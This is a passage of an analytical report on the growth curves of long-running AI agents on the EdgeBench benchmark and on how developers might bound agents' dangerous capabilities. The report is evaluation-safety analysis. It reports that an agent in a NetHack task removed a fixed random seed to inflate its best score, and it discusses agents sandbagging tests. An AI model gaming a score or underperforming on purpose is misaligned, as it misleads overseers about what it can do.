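Because the score is the best result so far, it can't fall, and an agent can raise it by making its results more variable. During task development, an agent playing the game NetHack removed a fixed random seed to improve its chance of one high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. Zhu and colleagues revised or dropped the tasks where they found such problems, but a best-so-far score still tends to rise with more attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which rates agents at different token budgets, discards comparisons between two points in the same run because the later score can't be lower.

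### The log-sigmoid fit

For each model, Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores over all 134 tasks and fitted

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

- S(t) is the average best score after t hours.
- Smax is the ceiling.
- tmid is the time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling.
- β sets how steep the curve is when time is on a logarithmic scale. With β = 0.93, going from a quarter of the ceiling to three quarters takes about an elevenfold increase in time. With β = 0.44 it takes nearly a 150-fold increase.

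The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and the fitted constants.

| Model | 2 h | 4 h | 6 h | 12 h | Smax | tmid (hours) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 | 0.44 |
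| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

For Opus 4.8 at 12 hours, the formula gives 55 / (1 + (0.8/12)^0.93), or 50.9, close to the actual 51.3. R² was at least 0.997 for every model. The same form also described each of the six task families when fitted separately, though less closely in the small ones.

Zhu and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid with four other curves, pooling the errors over 12-, 28- and 72-hour runs:

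| Curve | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Log-linear (a straight line in log time) | 0.717 |

The first four are all S-shaped curves with ceilings, and their errors differ by at most 0.014 points on a 100-point scale. Zhu and colleagues accept that the fit doesn't distinguish among the closest of them, and call their choice "a mechanistic preference, not an empirical exclusion". The log-linear curve fits clearly worse, which is good evidence that average growth isn't log-linear, but its error is still only 0.717 points. If an error of 0.39 corresponds to an R² of 0.998, then with the same spread of scores an error of 0.717 corresponds to about 0.993, so a curve with no ceiling can also have an R² above 0.99.

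### How much of the rise is luck?

An agent that keeps trying has more chances to hit on a good result, so its best score would rise even if it learned nothing. To check this, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. It either worked continuously or made six two-hour attempts from scratch, with only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

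So repeated luck doesn't explain the whole rise for this model. But the 6.9-point difference includes more than learning, because the continuous agent kept its files as well as its history of feedback, while the restarted agent had to rebuild its program every two hours. Having to rebuild would put an agent behind even if it remembered everything it had learned.

In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-5.5 worked on 14 tasks in a loop that regularly started a new session with an empty context but kept the files, including a progress log with the judge's feedback. It averaged 43.4 in the loop and 42.6 in one continuing session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 in the loop and 26.1 in one session. Neither model seems to have lost anything from the fresh starts, so most of the benefit of continuing probably comes from the files the agent has saved. Running the loop with the other files but without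 the log would help show how much of that benefit comes from recorded lessons and how much from finished work.

### Forecasting the second half of a run

Zhu and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours alone and used it to predict the remaining hours, up to hour 12. The typical error was below 1 point for all five models. They report an R² of at least 0.997. This probably describes the whole curve, because an R² that high over the held-out hours alone would require errors of less than a tenth of a point.

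GPT-5.4's scores departed most noticeably from their forecast. Its service had many more interruptions than GPT-5.5's, especially after the sixth hour, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that these partly explain the difference. No one could have predicted this from the first 6.5 hours of scores.

The step from 6.5 to 12 hours is only 0.9 doublings, and scores changed little over it. The models gained between 2.0 and 4.5 points from hour 6 to hour 12, so an error approaching 1 point would be a large share of the change. A much cruder method, extending a straight line in log time through each model's scores at 4 and 6 hours, also meets the 1-point standard. Its typical error at 8, 10 and 12 hours is between 0.1 and 1.0 points for the five models. By hour 12 the line is too high by 0.9 to 1.5 points for three of them, which again suggests that growth slows even in log time. But the line has no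 ceiling, so a forecast this short can succeed whether or not the growth-curve model's ceiling is real.

The study also includes 28-hour runs of four models on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs of two models on 18 tasks. The log-sigmoid fitted these with an R² of at least 0.993. Because these fits used the complete trajectories, they show that a log-sigmoid can describe three days of work, but they don't show that the curve fitted at hour 12 would have predicted days two and three. That would be a much harder test, since 12 to 72 hours is 2.6 doublings, but ByteDance Seed has the data to run it.

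Other researchers have tried a longer forecast on single tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, took 252 combinations of task and model from the 51 tasks that ByteDance Seed has made public. They fitted two curves to the scores at 2 and 4 hours, with help from other tasks of the same kind, and predicted the score at 12 hours. One was the log-sigmoid. The other was a "retry curve",

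S(t) = Smax × (1 − ε^(t/T))

which describes an agent that makes repeated independent attempts, where ε is the chance that one attempt fails and T is the time it takes. The median error at 12 hours was 10.9 percent of the actual score for the log-sigmoid and 10.7 percent for the retry curve. About 38 percent of the log-sigmoid's forecasts missed by 20 percent or more.

Repeating the 4-hour score would have given a median error of about 14 percent, so neither curve adds much on a typical task. The curves' accuracy also cannot show how agents improve, because a formula for pure retrying did as well as one meant to describe accumulated learning. The restart experiment is better evidence on that question.

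### Why growth might follow this curve

Zhu and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a theory of how an agent makes progress on a task:

1. Divide the task's score into many small units, such as one passing test or one proved lemma. Each unit is locked at first, and once the agent unlocks it, it stays unlocked.
2. Unlocked units help with locked ones. A program that runs, for example, makes it possible to find the next bug. The chance that a locked unit opens is proportional to the total help it receives.
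3. Assume that this help is well mixed, so that the total help passing from unlocked to locked units depends only on how much of the score is in each group. If the agent has unlocked a share x of the attainable score, growth is then proportional to x(1 − x). It is slow at first because little is available to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow at the end because little remains.
4. Assume that each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by the same factor. An agent that searches at a steady rate then advances one level each time its total hours grow by that factor, so progress depends on the logarithm of time.

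Together these give

dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

and solving this equation produces the log-sigmoid. A single task with a few large units would still move in jumps, but the jumps would average out over many tasks.

The average follows a single log-sigmoid only under three further conditions. The tasks' midpoints must be closely aligned, so that the agent gets halfway on all of them after a similar number of hours. The tasks must also have similar speeds (values of β), and the set of attainable gains must stay fixed. If a weak approach starts to produce gains only after several days, the ceiling changes. Zhu and colleagues add that the theory can fail when tasks have bottlenecks, or when progress follows a fixed rhythm such as a daily release of new data.

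The published trajectories make the first of these conditions doubtful. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a web summary of the study, describes agents that improve steadily, gain quickly and then level off, or stay stuck for hours before breaking through. The midpoints therefore differ widely between tasks. Zhu and colleagues say that if midpoints are widely spread, the average can still be smooth and S-shaped, but the fitted constants become "window-dependent summaries" of the mix of tasks. A 12-hour fit and a 72-hour fit could then give different ceilings for the same agent.

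### Smooth averages from jumpy tasks

As in the earlier example of ten skills, sudden jumps could add up to a smooth curve. Suppose the agent's score on each EdgeBench task jumped once, from zero to its final value. If the jump times were spread widely on a logarithmic scale, with most of them in the middle, the average score would follow an S-curve that could be hard to tell from a log-sigmoid.

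On this reading, GPT-5.5's constants imply that a quarter of its eventual gains would come within the first 7 minutes, half within 54 minutes, and the last quarter after about 7 hours. β would measure how spread out the jumps are, but not whether one success helps with the next. Real tasks have more than one jump, so the example isn't a serious rival theory, but it does show that a smooth average curve can arise without a network of units that help to unlock one another.

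Zhu and colleagues find that the fit improves steadily as they average over more tasks, from one up to all 134, and they call the law a regularity of the population. That description is fair, but averaging almost any collection of bounded, rising curves would produce the same improvement, so the improvement isn't separate evidence for the log-sigmoid.

The jumps on single tasks are large. In one run at the gravitational-wave task, only 27 of GPT-5.5's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The biggest gain, from 52.3 to 59.7, came in the fifth hour, when it calibrated its model of the two orbiting black holes. On a task that asks for the lowest-cost ordering of 1,000 items, GLM-5.1's average score over its runs was 2.0 after two hours, 2.1 after four and 23.6 after six, so a forecast from the first two averages would have missed almost all of the gain.

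Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts of individual runs more broadly. They collected runs by research agents from public sources, gave language models and a curve-fitting program at most the first fifth of each run, and asked them to predict how the best score would change. A forecast scores 0 if it is no better than repeating the last score and 1 if it is perfect. For single runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11, Claude Opus 5 −0.05 and the curve-fitting program −0.08. These runs came from eight sources that publish every evaluation, which excludes EdgeBench because it publishes only the best score so far.

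Forecasts for groups of runs were better. Given the first fifth of all the runs at a task, the models predicted the median final score with a skill of 0.33 and 0.34. They also ranked tasks fairly well by how much improvement remained. This matches the main pattern in EdgeBench, where the average is far more predictable than any of its parts. A developer who wants to know whether one customer's agent will suddenly master a dangerous task needs a forecast for an individual run, and those forecasts failed.

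### Ceilings and crossings

The fitted curves give specific predictions for longer runs, some of them surprising. The calculations below are this report's, not Zhu and colleagues'. The results are rough because they use the published constants, which are rounded to one or two digits.

GLM-5.1 scored 37.4 at 12 hours, fourth of the five models, but its fitted ceiling of 63 is the highest. According to the curve, it would overtake Opus 4.8 after about 360 hours, or 15 days, and reach 90 percent of its ceiling after about 700 hours. The longest runs in the study lasted 72 hours and covered only two models.

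Between 2 and 12 hours, GLM-5.1's score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Each doubling of time added about the same amount: 4.4 points from 2 to 4 hours, 4.5 from 4 to 8, and 4.5 from 6 to 12. A log-sigmoid is nearly straight around its midpoint, and GLM-5.1's midpoint of 4.8 hours is in the middle of this range. The curve is also symmetrical in log time, so the ceiling must be twice the score at the midpoint. The figure of 63 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the unseen upper half of the curve mirrors the lower half.

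Other curves fit the same six published scores (at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 hours) about as well. The table compares the published curve with two log-sigmoids whose ceilings are fixed in advance, and with a straight line in log time.

| Curve for GLM-5.1 | Largest error, 2–12 h (points) | Score at 100 h | Score at 1,000 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid, ceiling 50 | 0.3 | 45 | 49 |
| Log-sigmoid, ceiling 63 (published) | 0.5 | 50 | 58 |
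| Log-sigmoid, ceiling 100 | 0.2 | 53 | 69 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.2 | 51 | 66 |

The published curve has the largest error partly because of rounding and partly because Zhu and colleagues also fitted it to the first two hours. Those early scores should narrow the range of possible ceilings if the log-sigmoid is the right shape, since the curves with ceilings of 50 and 100 differ by more than 2 points after half an hour. But the first two hours of work are a poor basis for estimating an agent's limit after six weeks.

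Zhu and colleagues similarly warn that the fitted ceiling "should not be interpreted as an indefinite upper bound" if longer work changes what an agent can reach. Changing the agent's setup can also change its scores. On the same 14 tasks as the progress-log experiment, GPT-5.4's average rose from 26.1 to 31.8 when the software had it write down a goal at the start and keep working until it met that goal. Because of service problems, some of those averages come from fewer than three runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

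The two leading models also change places when their curves are extended. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points at 12 hours, but its ceiling is 55 and GPT-5.5's is 60. The published constants put the crossing at about 56 hours, with both models at about 54. Those constants are rounded, and an error of up to half a unit in the last digit of each could move the crossing to anywhere between about 28 and 111 hours. This range doesn't account for noise in the scores or the choice of curve.

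The comparison also reflects the software and context window each model used. Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, mostly with a context window of 1 million tokens, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex with 256,000. On 42 tasks where Zhu and colleagues tried Opus 4.8 with both window sizes, it scored 4.4 points higher at 12 hours with the larger one. That difference is bigger than Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on the full benchmark, so with similar windows GPT-5.5 might have been ahead well before hour 12.

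In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found crossings in practice when they ran a model of their own on 49 of the public tasks, leaving out tasks that had faults or that an agent could pass by cheating. Across 784 runs, they compared a single agent with teams in which a lead agent could hire up to two, four or eight others, and fitted the log-sigmoid to each team size. The single agent led at first, while the teams were still hiring and planning. The teams with up to two and up to four hires overtook it after about 0.4 hours and finished 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead, respectively. Zarov and colleagues advise caution because these differences are small.

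Their single agent also shows why the midpoint is a poor measure of capability. It reached half of its fitted ceiling in 0.30 hours, sooner than any of the five models in the original study, but its final average score was only 18.5. Because an agent can approach a low ceiling quickly, a developer can't tell how fast it learns just from when its scores level off.

Zhu and colleagues measure learning speed differently, as the points an agent gains in its first two hours. They used 18 tasks on which successive models made similar first attempts. The two-hour gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the trend among the leading models is a doubling roughly every three months. These figures compare different models, so they don't describe how any one agent develops. But such rapid improvement limits how long a fitted curve stays useful, because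 a customer who keeps an agent for a year will probably receive a new model in that time, and the old model's constants will no longer apply.

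## Claims about runs longer than any tested

Suppose the 100 items in the invented study are dangerous tasks, and the developer has decided that an agent needs special safeguards once it can pass 40 percent of them. The six runs averaged 37 percent after 320 tasks, and none of them went further. Some customers will take their agents to 10,000 tasks, so the developer fits a curve and extends it. The answer depends on the curve. If x is the number of doublings of experience since 10 tasks, here are two candidates:

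flattening curve: score = 39 − 19 × 0.6375ˣ

climbing curve: score = 20 + 7.6 × √x

| Tasks completed | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 1,280 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed mean (percent) | 20 | 26 | 31 | 34 | 36 | 37 | | |
| Flattening curve | 20.0 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| Climbing curve | 20.0 | 27.6 | 30.7 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 44.0 |

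Both curves pass within one standard error of every observed mean. The flattening curve is a power law with a ceiling of 39 percent. Each doubling of the number of tasks closes 36 percent of the remaining gap to that ceiling, so the curve never reaches the danger line at 40 percent. The climbing curve has no ceiling and crosses the line at about 1,200 tasks, less than four times the length of the longest run tested. A customer who gives the agent twenty tasks a day would reach 1,200 in two months.

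The usual statistics don't settle the choice. The Akaike criterion slightly favours the climbing curve because it has one constant fewer. The criterion is 4.9 for that curve's best fit and 6.0 for the best of the eight forms compared earlier. Even a study four times as long might not be enough, because at 1,280 tasks the curves differ by only 1.9 points, about one standard error of a six-run average.

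### From a curve to a claim

A claim that the agent will stay below 40 percent for 10,000 tasks therefore needs more than a good fit. It rests on six premises:

1. Growth keeps the form of the fitted curve beyond the tested horizon.
2. No new source of improvement opens after that point.
3. Customers give the agent experience similar to the experience in the study.
4. The model, the tools and the memory system stay the same.
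5. The tests drew out everything the agent could do.
6. The bound holds for the fastest-growing run as well as for the average.

Better data from runs of up to 320 tasks would help with the last premise and a little with the first. The other four premises concern things the scores don't measure.

### How far a good fit carries

The two curves already cast doubt on the premise that the form will hold. A developer could reply that forecasters in other fields routinely extend fitted curves, often with success. Epidemiologists do it with some of the same S-shaped curves, and they can later compare their forecasts with what happened.

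Zhao, Musa and colleagues (2019), in *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, fitted three growth curves to case counts from the 2015–2016 Zika epidemic in eight Brazilian states. The best curve had an R² above 0.995 in every state. They then deleted the latest weeks of data, refitted the curve and checked whether it still gave the same final size. It did so only once the data extended past the turning point, the point at which weekly cases stop rising. In Acre, data up to nine days after the turning point gave an interval of 576 to 1,239 cases for the final size. One more week of data narrowed it to 747 to 797, and the estimate from the complete data was 783. In Bahia, almost three weeks after the turning point, the interval of 46,852 to 53,646 still excluded the complete-data estimate of 55,472.

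The 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease on British farms gave similar results. Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, used the equation

new cases per day = r × Cᵖ

where C is the number of cases so far. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and slower if p is smaller. With 10 to 15 days of data, p could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.0. With 20 days or more it was about 0.6, clearly below exponential growth, and the forecasts for the next ten days were useful. After the peak, the researchers switched to a version with a ceiling, which missed much of the epidemic's long tail. In its last 140 days the outbreak still averaged three new reports a day. That adds up to about 420, a fifth of the 2,026 infected farms. An agent that seems to have nearly stopped improving could also gain a good deal if it has long enough.

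A slowdown may not even mean that growth is going to stop. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the spread of COVID-19 in Spain under lockdown. In their model people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, and each infected person eventually infects

R = R₀ × p / (p + q)

others, where R₀ is the number without a lockdown. If R is below 1, cases peak and decline. If it is above 1, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again at a lower rate, until the virus runs out of people to infect. The curve bends in both cases. The researchers fitted the model to data up to March 29, 2020. It matched the past well, but the 95 percent range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The model gave only a 26 percent chance that there would be a peak under the existing measures.

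The peak came around April 18. Spain had tightened its lockdown on March 30, so the forecast may have been reasonable for the conditions it assumed. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with simulated data that contained no errors, the range of possible futures was still wide, so cleaner measurements would not have removed the uncertainty. They also note that logistic and similar curves cannot represent growth that slows without stopping. A researcher who fits only curves with ceilings to an agent's scores assumes, before seeing any data, that the scores will level off.

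The best defence of this premise is therefore that short extrapolations often work, particularly after the curve has clearly bent, and that a developer can base the claim on the highest curve that the data don't rule out. For the invented agent, using that curve would mean giving up the claim of 40 percent.

### When something new begins

An agent could find a procedure that makes many other tasks possible, or its memory system could start to behave differently as the store grows. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) provides some evidence that memory systems do change in this way. Spencer wrote a program that invents facts about fictional people and turns them into months of chats and emails. In the longest test, several memory systems stored nine weeks of messages for each of six of these people. Claude Haiku 4.5 then used each system to answer 108 questions about them as of weeks 3, 6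 and 9, three times each.

| Percent correct | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map (a short summary kept within a size limit) | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Graph (linked facts, no size limit) | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| Layered system (graph plus summary) | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Vector search (the most similar records) | 75.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Full history (the model reads every message) | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 |

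At week 3 the curated map was the best of the four memory systems. By week 9 it was third, 12 points behind the graph system. Extending a straight line through the graph system's first two scores gives 82 percent at week 9, but the system scored 90.

The map did worse over time because it deleted old entries to stay within its limit. Its score on questions about the earliest weeks fell from 96 to 72 percent, while the model that read the full history answered nearly all of them correctly at every checkpoint. The amount of text the model read from the map hardly changed over time, which suggests that the map was already close to its limit when it was in the lead. The cause of its later failure was probably present by week 3, before it had much effect on the score.

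The full-history scores also rose, by 6.5 points, even though that method has no store to improve, so the later questions were probably easier. Some of the graph's gain must come from this too. The map went from 1 point behind the full history to more than 10 points behind, a much larger loss than the drop in its own scores.

There were only six simulated users. In the original AI grader's scores, the balance shifted towards the graph for five of them and stayed the same for one (p = 0.063). When Spencer had another company's model regrade everything, the balance shifted for all six (p = 0.031, the lowest value this test can give with six users). The questions measure factual recall, and an agent's skill at difficult tasks may develop quite differently. Still, a system's standing changed substantially over a threefold increase in experience, and the claim about the invented agent covers a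 31-fold increase.

A developer can respond to this objection by having experts write the most useful notes they can for the dangerous tasks and adding those notes to a frozen copy of the agent's memory. If the agent still fails, better notes of that kind are unlikely to make it dangerous, however long it takes to accumulate them. This result is stronger evidence than a flat curve because it doesn't depend on when the agent would have found the procedures. But the experiment covers only procedures the experts know, and an agent might discover others.

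### Customers who differ from the study

The runs in a study usually receive a mixture of tasks. If one task in ten teaches the invented agent something relevant to the dangerous items, each run has had only 32 relevant tasks by the tested horizon. A security consultant whose agent does only relevant tasks will pass that number in two days. A hostile user could go further by choosing tasks that teach the agent what it lacks, or by copying in notes from other agents. If the product allows such imports, one agent's memory could contain the work of hundreds of agents, and a count of its own tasks would be a poor measure of what it has learned.

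The developer can address much of this by testing some runs on the most dangerous plausible stream of work and basing the claim on those runs. Imported notes are harder to cover. The software could block them or add the experience that produced them to the agent's own count.

The product will also change as customers connect new tools and the developer replaces the model. Forecasts of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa failed partly for a comparable reason. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) report in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* that most models overestimated the epidemic's peak and final size, in part because they didn't allow for people changing their behaviour in response to it. The researchers advise treating early forecasts that extend more than a few weeks ahead as scenarios.

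As with a reported plateau, the developer can make the claim conditional on the product not changing, and retest after any change. The retest has to include old memories. A stronger model may make better use of its predecessor's notes than the predecessor could, so testing it only with an empty memory could miss the most capable agents in use. Retesting with frozen copies from runs of several ages would show whether this happens.

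### Ability that the tests miss

A test can understate what an agent can do if it allows too few attempts, gives poor instructions or leaves out a useful tool. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because tools and testing methods keep improving. Showing that an agent can't do something requires an upper bound, which such a test doesn't provide.

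If tests understate an agent's ability by a constant amount, the whole curve is lower, and a margin could cover the difference. A growing shortfall is worse because it also changes the curve's shape. Suppose an agent's true ability rises from 40 to 50 percent, but the tests elicit 90 percent of that ability at the start and only 72 percent later. The score is 36 percent both times, so the agent appears to have reached a plateau. This could happen if each test item has a fixed budget of steps and the agent spends more of them reading its notes as its memory grows.

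The agent might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers can either find a method that overcomes it or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. For an agent with memory, they would need to check for sandbagging at late checkpoints too, since the agent may by then have stored information about how its developer tests it.

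Testers can make it less likely that measured scores fall far short of what an agent can achieve by allowing many attempts, letting experts improve the instructions and comparing their results with what customers achieve. These steps cannot show that the shortfall is zero, so the developer still needs a margin between the highest plausible score and the danger threshold.

### Prediction intervals for a new run

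The remaining premise is that the bound covers unusual runs. A confidence interval gives a range for the average over all possible runs, and its width shrinks towards zero as the study adds runs. A prediction interval gives a range for one new run, such as the next customer's, so it stays at least as wide as the real differences between runs.

Take the invented agent at 320 tasks. If the runs' slopes have a standard deviation of 1 point per doubling, their true levels will differ by about 5 points after five doublings. Luck on a 100-item test adds another 4.8, so the six scores have a standard deviation s of about 7. With N runs, the two 95 percent intervals are

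average: mean ± t × s / √N

new run: mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/N)

With six runs, t is 2.57, which gives an interval of 30 to 44 percent for the average and 18 to 56 percent for a new run's score. The developer cares about the new run's ability, not its luck on one test. Excluding that luck gives a one-sided 95 percent upper limit of about 49 percent, so the claim that agents stay below 40 percent already fails at the tested horizon. The claim is even harder to defend at longer horizons. If each run keeps its own slope, the spread between runs grows from 5 points to 10 by 10,000 tasks.

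These calculations assume that differences between runs follow a normal distribution, but a cruder method does not. If all runs come from the same process, a new run is as likely as any other to be the best, so it has a one in seven chance of beating the best of six earlier runs. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of runs would beat the best one tested, the developer needs 299 runs.

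A 95 percent limit is also weak protection for a popular product. Even if the limit is exactly right, 500 of 10,000 customers will have agents above it, so some agents will have the ability. The developer could still argue, perhaps rightly, that the risk is small because an agent slightly above the limit does little harm or because not every owner of a capable agent will misuse it.

### Averaging over curves

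If several curves fit, a researcher can combine their forecasts instead of picking one. A common rule weights each curve in proportion to e^(−AIC/2), so curves with a lower AIC count for more. For the eight forms compared earlier, the weighted forecast at 10,000 tasks is about 36 percent, and the forms whose forecasts clearly exceed 40 percent together have about 16 percent of the weight.

Adding the climbing curve to the list raises the weighted forecast to 39 percent and the weight above the danger line from 16 to 40 percent, although the agent has not changed. The weighted forecast is below 40 percent with or without that curve, so a developer who reported only the forecast would hide most of the difference. The weights cover only the curves that somebody thought to include, and they are based only on scores up to 320 tasks.

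Chowell and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of epidemic model to limit dependence on any one. This helps if the models make different mistakes. Many early models of the Ebola epidemic assumed exponential growth, and their average would also have been too high. The curves considered for an inability claim should therefore include some that keep rising, and the developer should report the highest plausible forecast as well as the average.

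### Backtesting over the same distance

A backtest forecasts later scores from earlier ones, as in the one-doubling test of the eight forms and Zhao and colleagues' shortened data sets. It should extrapolate experience by the same factor as the claim. EdgeBench's forecasts extrapolated from 6.5 to 12 hours, a factor of less than two, so they provide little evidence about a claim that extrapolates by a factor of 31.

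Suppose the developer wants to make a claim about runs of up to 1,280 tasks, four times the longest tested. The matching backtest uses the first four averages, which go up to 80 tasks, to predict the score at 320 tasks, where the observed score was 37.

| Form | Forecast for 320 tasks | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 44.2 | +7.2 |
| Power law with a ceiling | 38.3 | +1.3 |
| Square root of doublings (the climbing curve) | 37.4 | +0.4 |
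| Saturating exponential | 34.3 | −2.7 |

The logarithmic curve does badly, but it overestimates the agent's ability, which is the cautious direction for a safety claim. The exponential underestimates it, which is the dangerous direction. The climbing curve comes closest, but its small advantage over the power law is not meaningful because the observed average has a standard error of about 2 points. This is also only one backtest, and the developer would need to repeat it with many agents and memory systems to learn how often fourfold forecasts go wrong.

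A claim up to 10,000 tasks can't be backtested with these data. It extends about 31 times beyond the 320 tasks tested, so an equivalent backtest would have to forecast the score at 320 tasks from the score at 10 alone. If fitting a curve takes at least 80 tasks, a 31-fold backtest needs a run of 2,500 tasks. That longer run would also reduce the extrapolation to 10,000 tasks from 31-fold to fourfold.

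### What an inability claim can rest on

A defensible claim about what an agent cannot do applies up to a stated limit on its experience, rather than forever. It also needs an upper bound on capability for a new run, a margin between that bound and the danger threshold, and a rule for what happens when the agent reaches the limit.

The invented agent can't meet a danger line of 40 percent, but suppose the line is 70. The developer chooses a limit of 1,280 tasks and uses the logarithmic curve, the highest of the plausible forms, which predicts an average of 46 percent at that point. Differences between runs and uncertainty about the average add about 16 points, so the upper limit for a new run is 62 percent. The remaining 8 points are the margin for ability that the tests missed. The developer can then claim that an agent with this model, these tools and this memory system will very probably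 stay below 70 percent for its first 1,280 tasks, or about nine weeks of use at twenty tasks a day.

When a run reaches the limit, the software can reset the agent's memory. This returns the agent to the start of its growth curve, where the claim applies again. The reset has to remove everything that carries experience forward, including saved programs, workflows and files that the agent wrote for itself. The reset fails if the customer can restore a backup. Many customers would also object, because the accumulated memory is much of what they are paying for.

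Capping the memory's size is a weaker safeguard, because an agent whose memory is full can still improve by replacing entries with more useful ones.

Retesting the agent is the alternative to resetting it. If the results up to 1,280 tasks are good enough to support another fourfold claim, the new limit is 5,120 tasks, and a further retest there could extend it to 20,480. Two retests would then cover the customer who reaches 10,000 tasks. Each retest has to finish before customers reach the current limit, with time left to interpret the scores. In the Toronto SARS outbreak, for example, it took 5 to 10 days to recognise each turning point with Hsieh and Cheng's method.

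The developer can often avoid extrapolating by giving a group of test agents work faster than any customer would, so that they stay more experienced than any agent in use. If a test agent crosses the danger line, the developer has weeks to respond. This method misses the effects of calendar time, such as outdated notes, and any changes that don't occur in the test runs. Testing frozen copies of agents from a sample of consenting customers would help detect both.

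### What developers' frameworks require

The large AI companies publish rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Those rules mostly treat ability as a property of a model, which a company measures before release and again when it changes the model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. An agent whose memory grows still runs on the same version of the model, so these rules alone would not trigger a retest. Other parts of the framework fit this problem better. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level, which should give warning if a model may reach that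 level before the next assessment. It also tries to test models with the kinds of software that people are likely to build around them, and testers could include a well-filled memory as part of that software.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, and adds analyses when it releases a significantly more capable one. This schedule depends on dates and new models, not on how much experience agents have accumulated. At twenty tasks a day, three to six months is about 1,800 to 3,600 tasks, or 6 to 11 times the invented study's tested horizon. If the climbing curve were right, the agent would cross the 40 percent line a month before the earliest report date.

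An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer of this kind, with tests that would leave room for a sixfold increase in the scale of its models before they reached a dangerous level. In a 2024 entry in its policy history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In the same update, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. By February 2026, the company was reporting that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research.

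OpenAI's position has moved in a similar direction. In the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had until then been confident that its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations, and that it would soon need safeguards it could rely on. OpenAI still based its approach on that document in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws. The newer framework is also the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

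Under the newer framework, OpenAI includes safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It also records why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning may no longer hold. For an agent with memory, one such condition could be completing more than 1,280 tasks since its last reset or retest.
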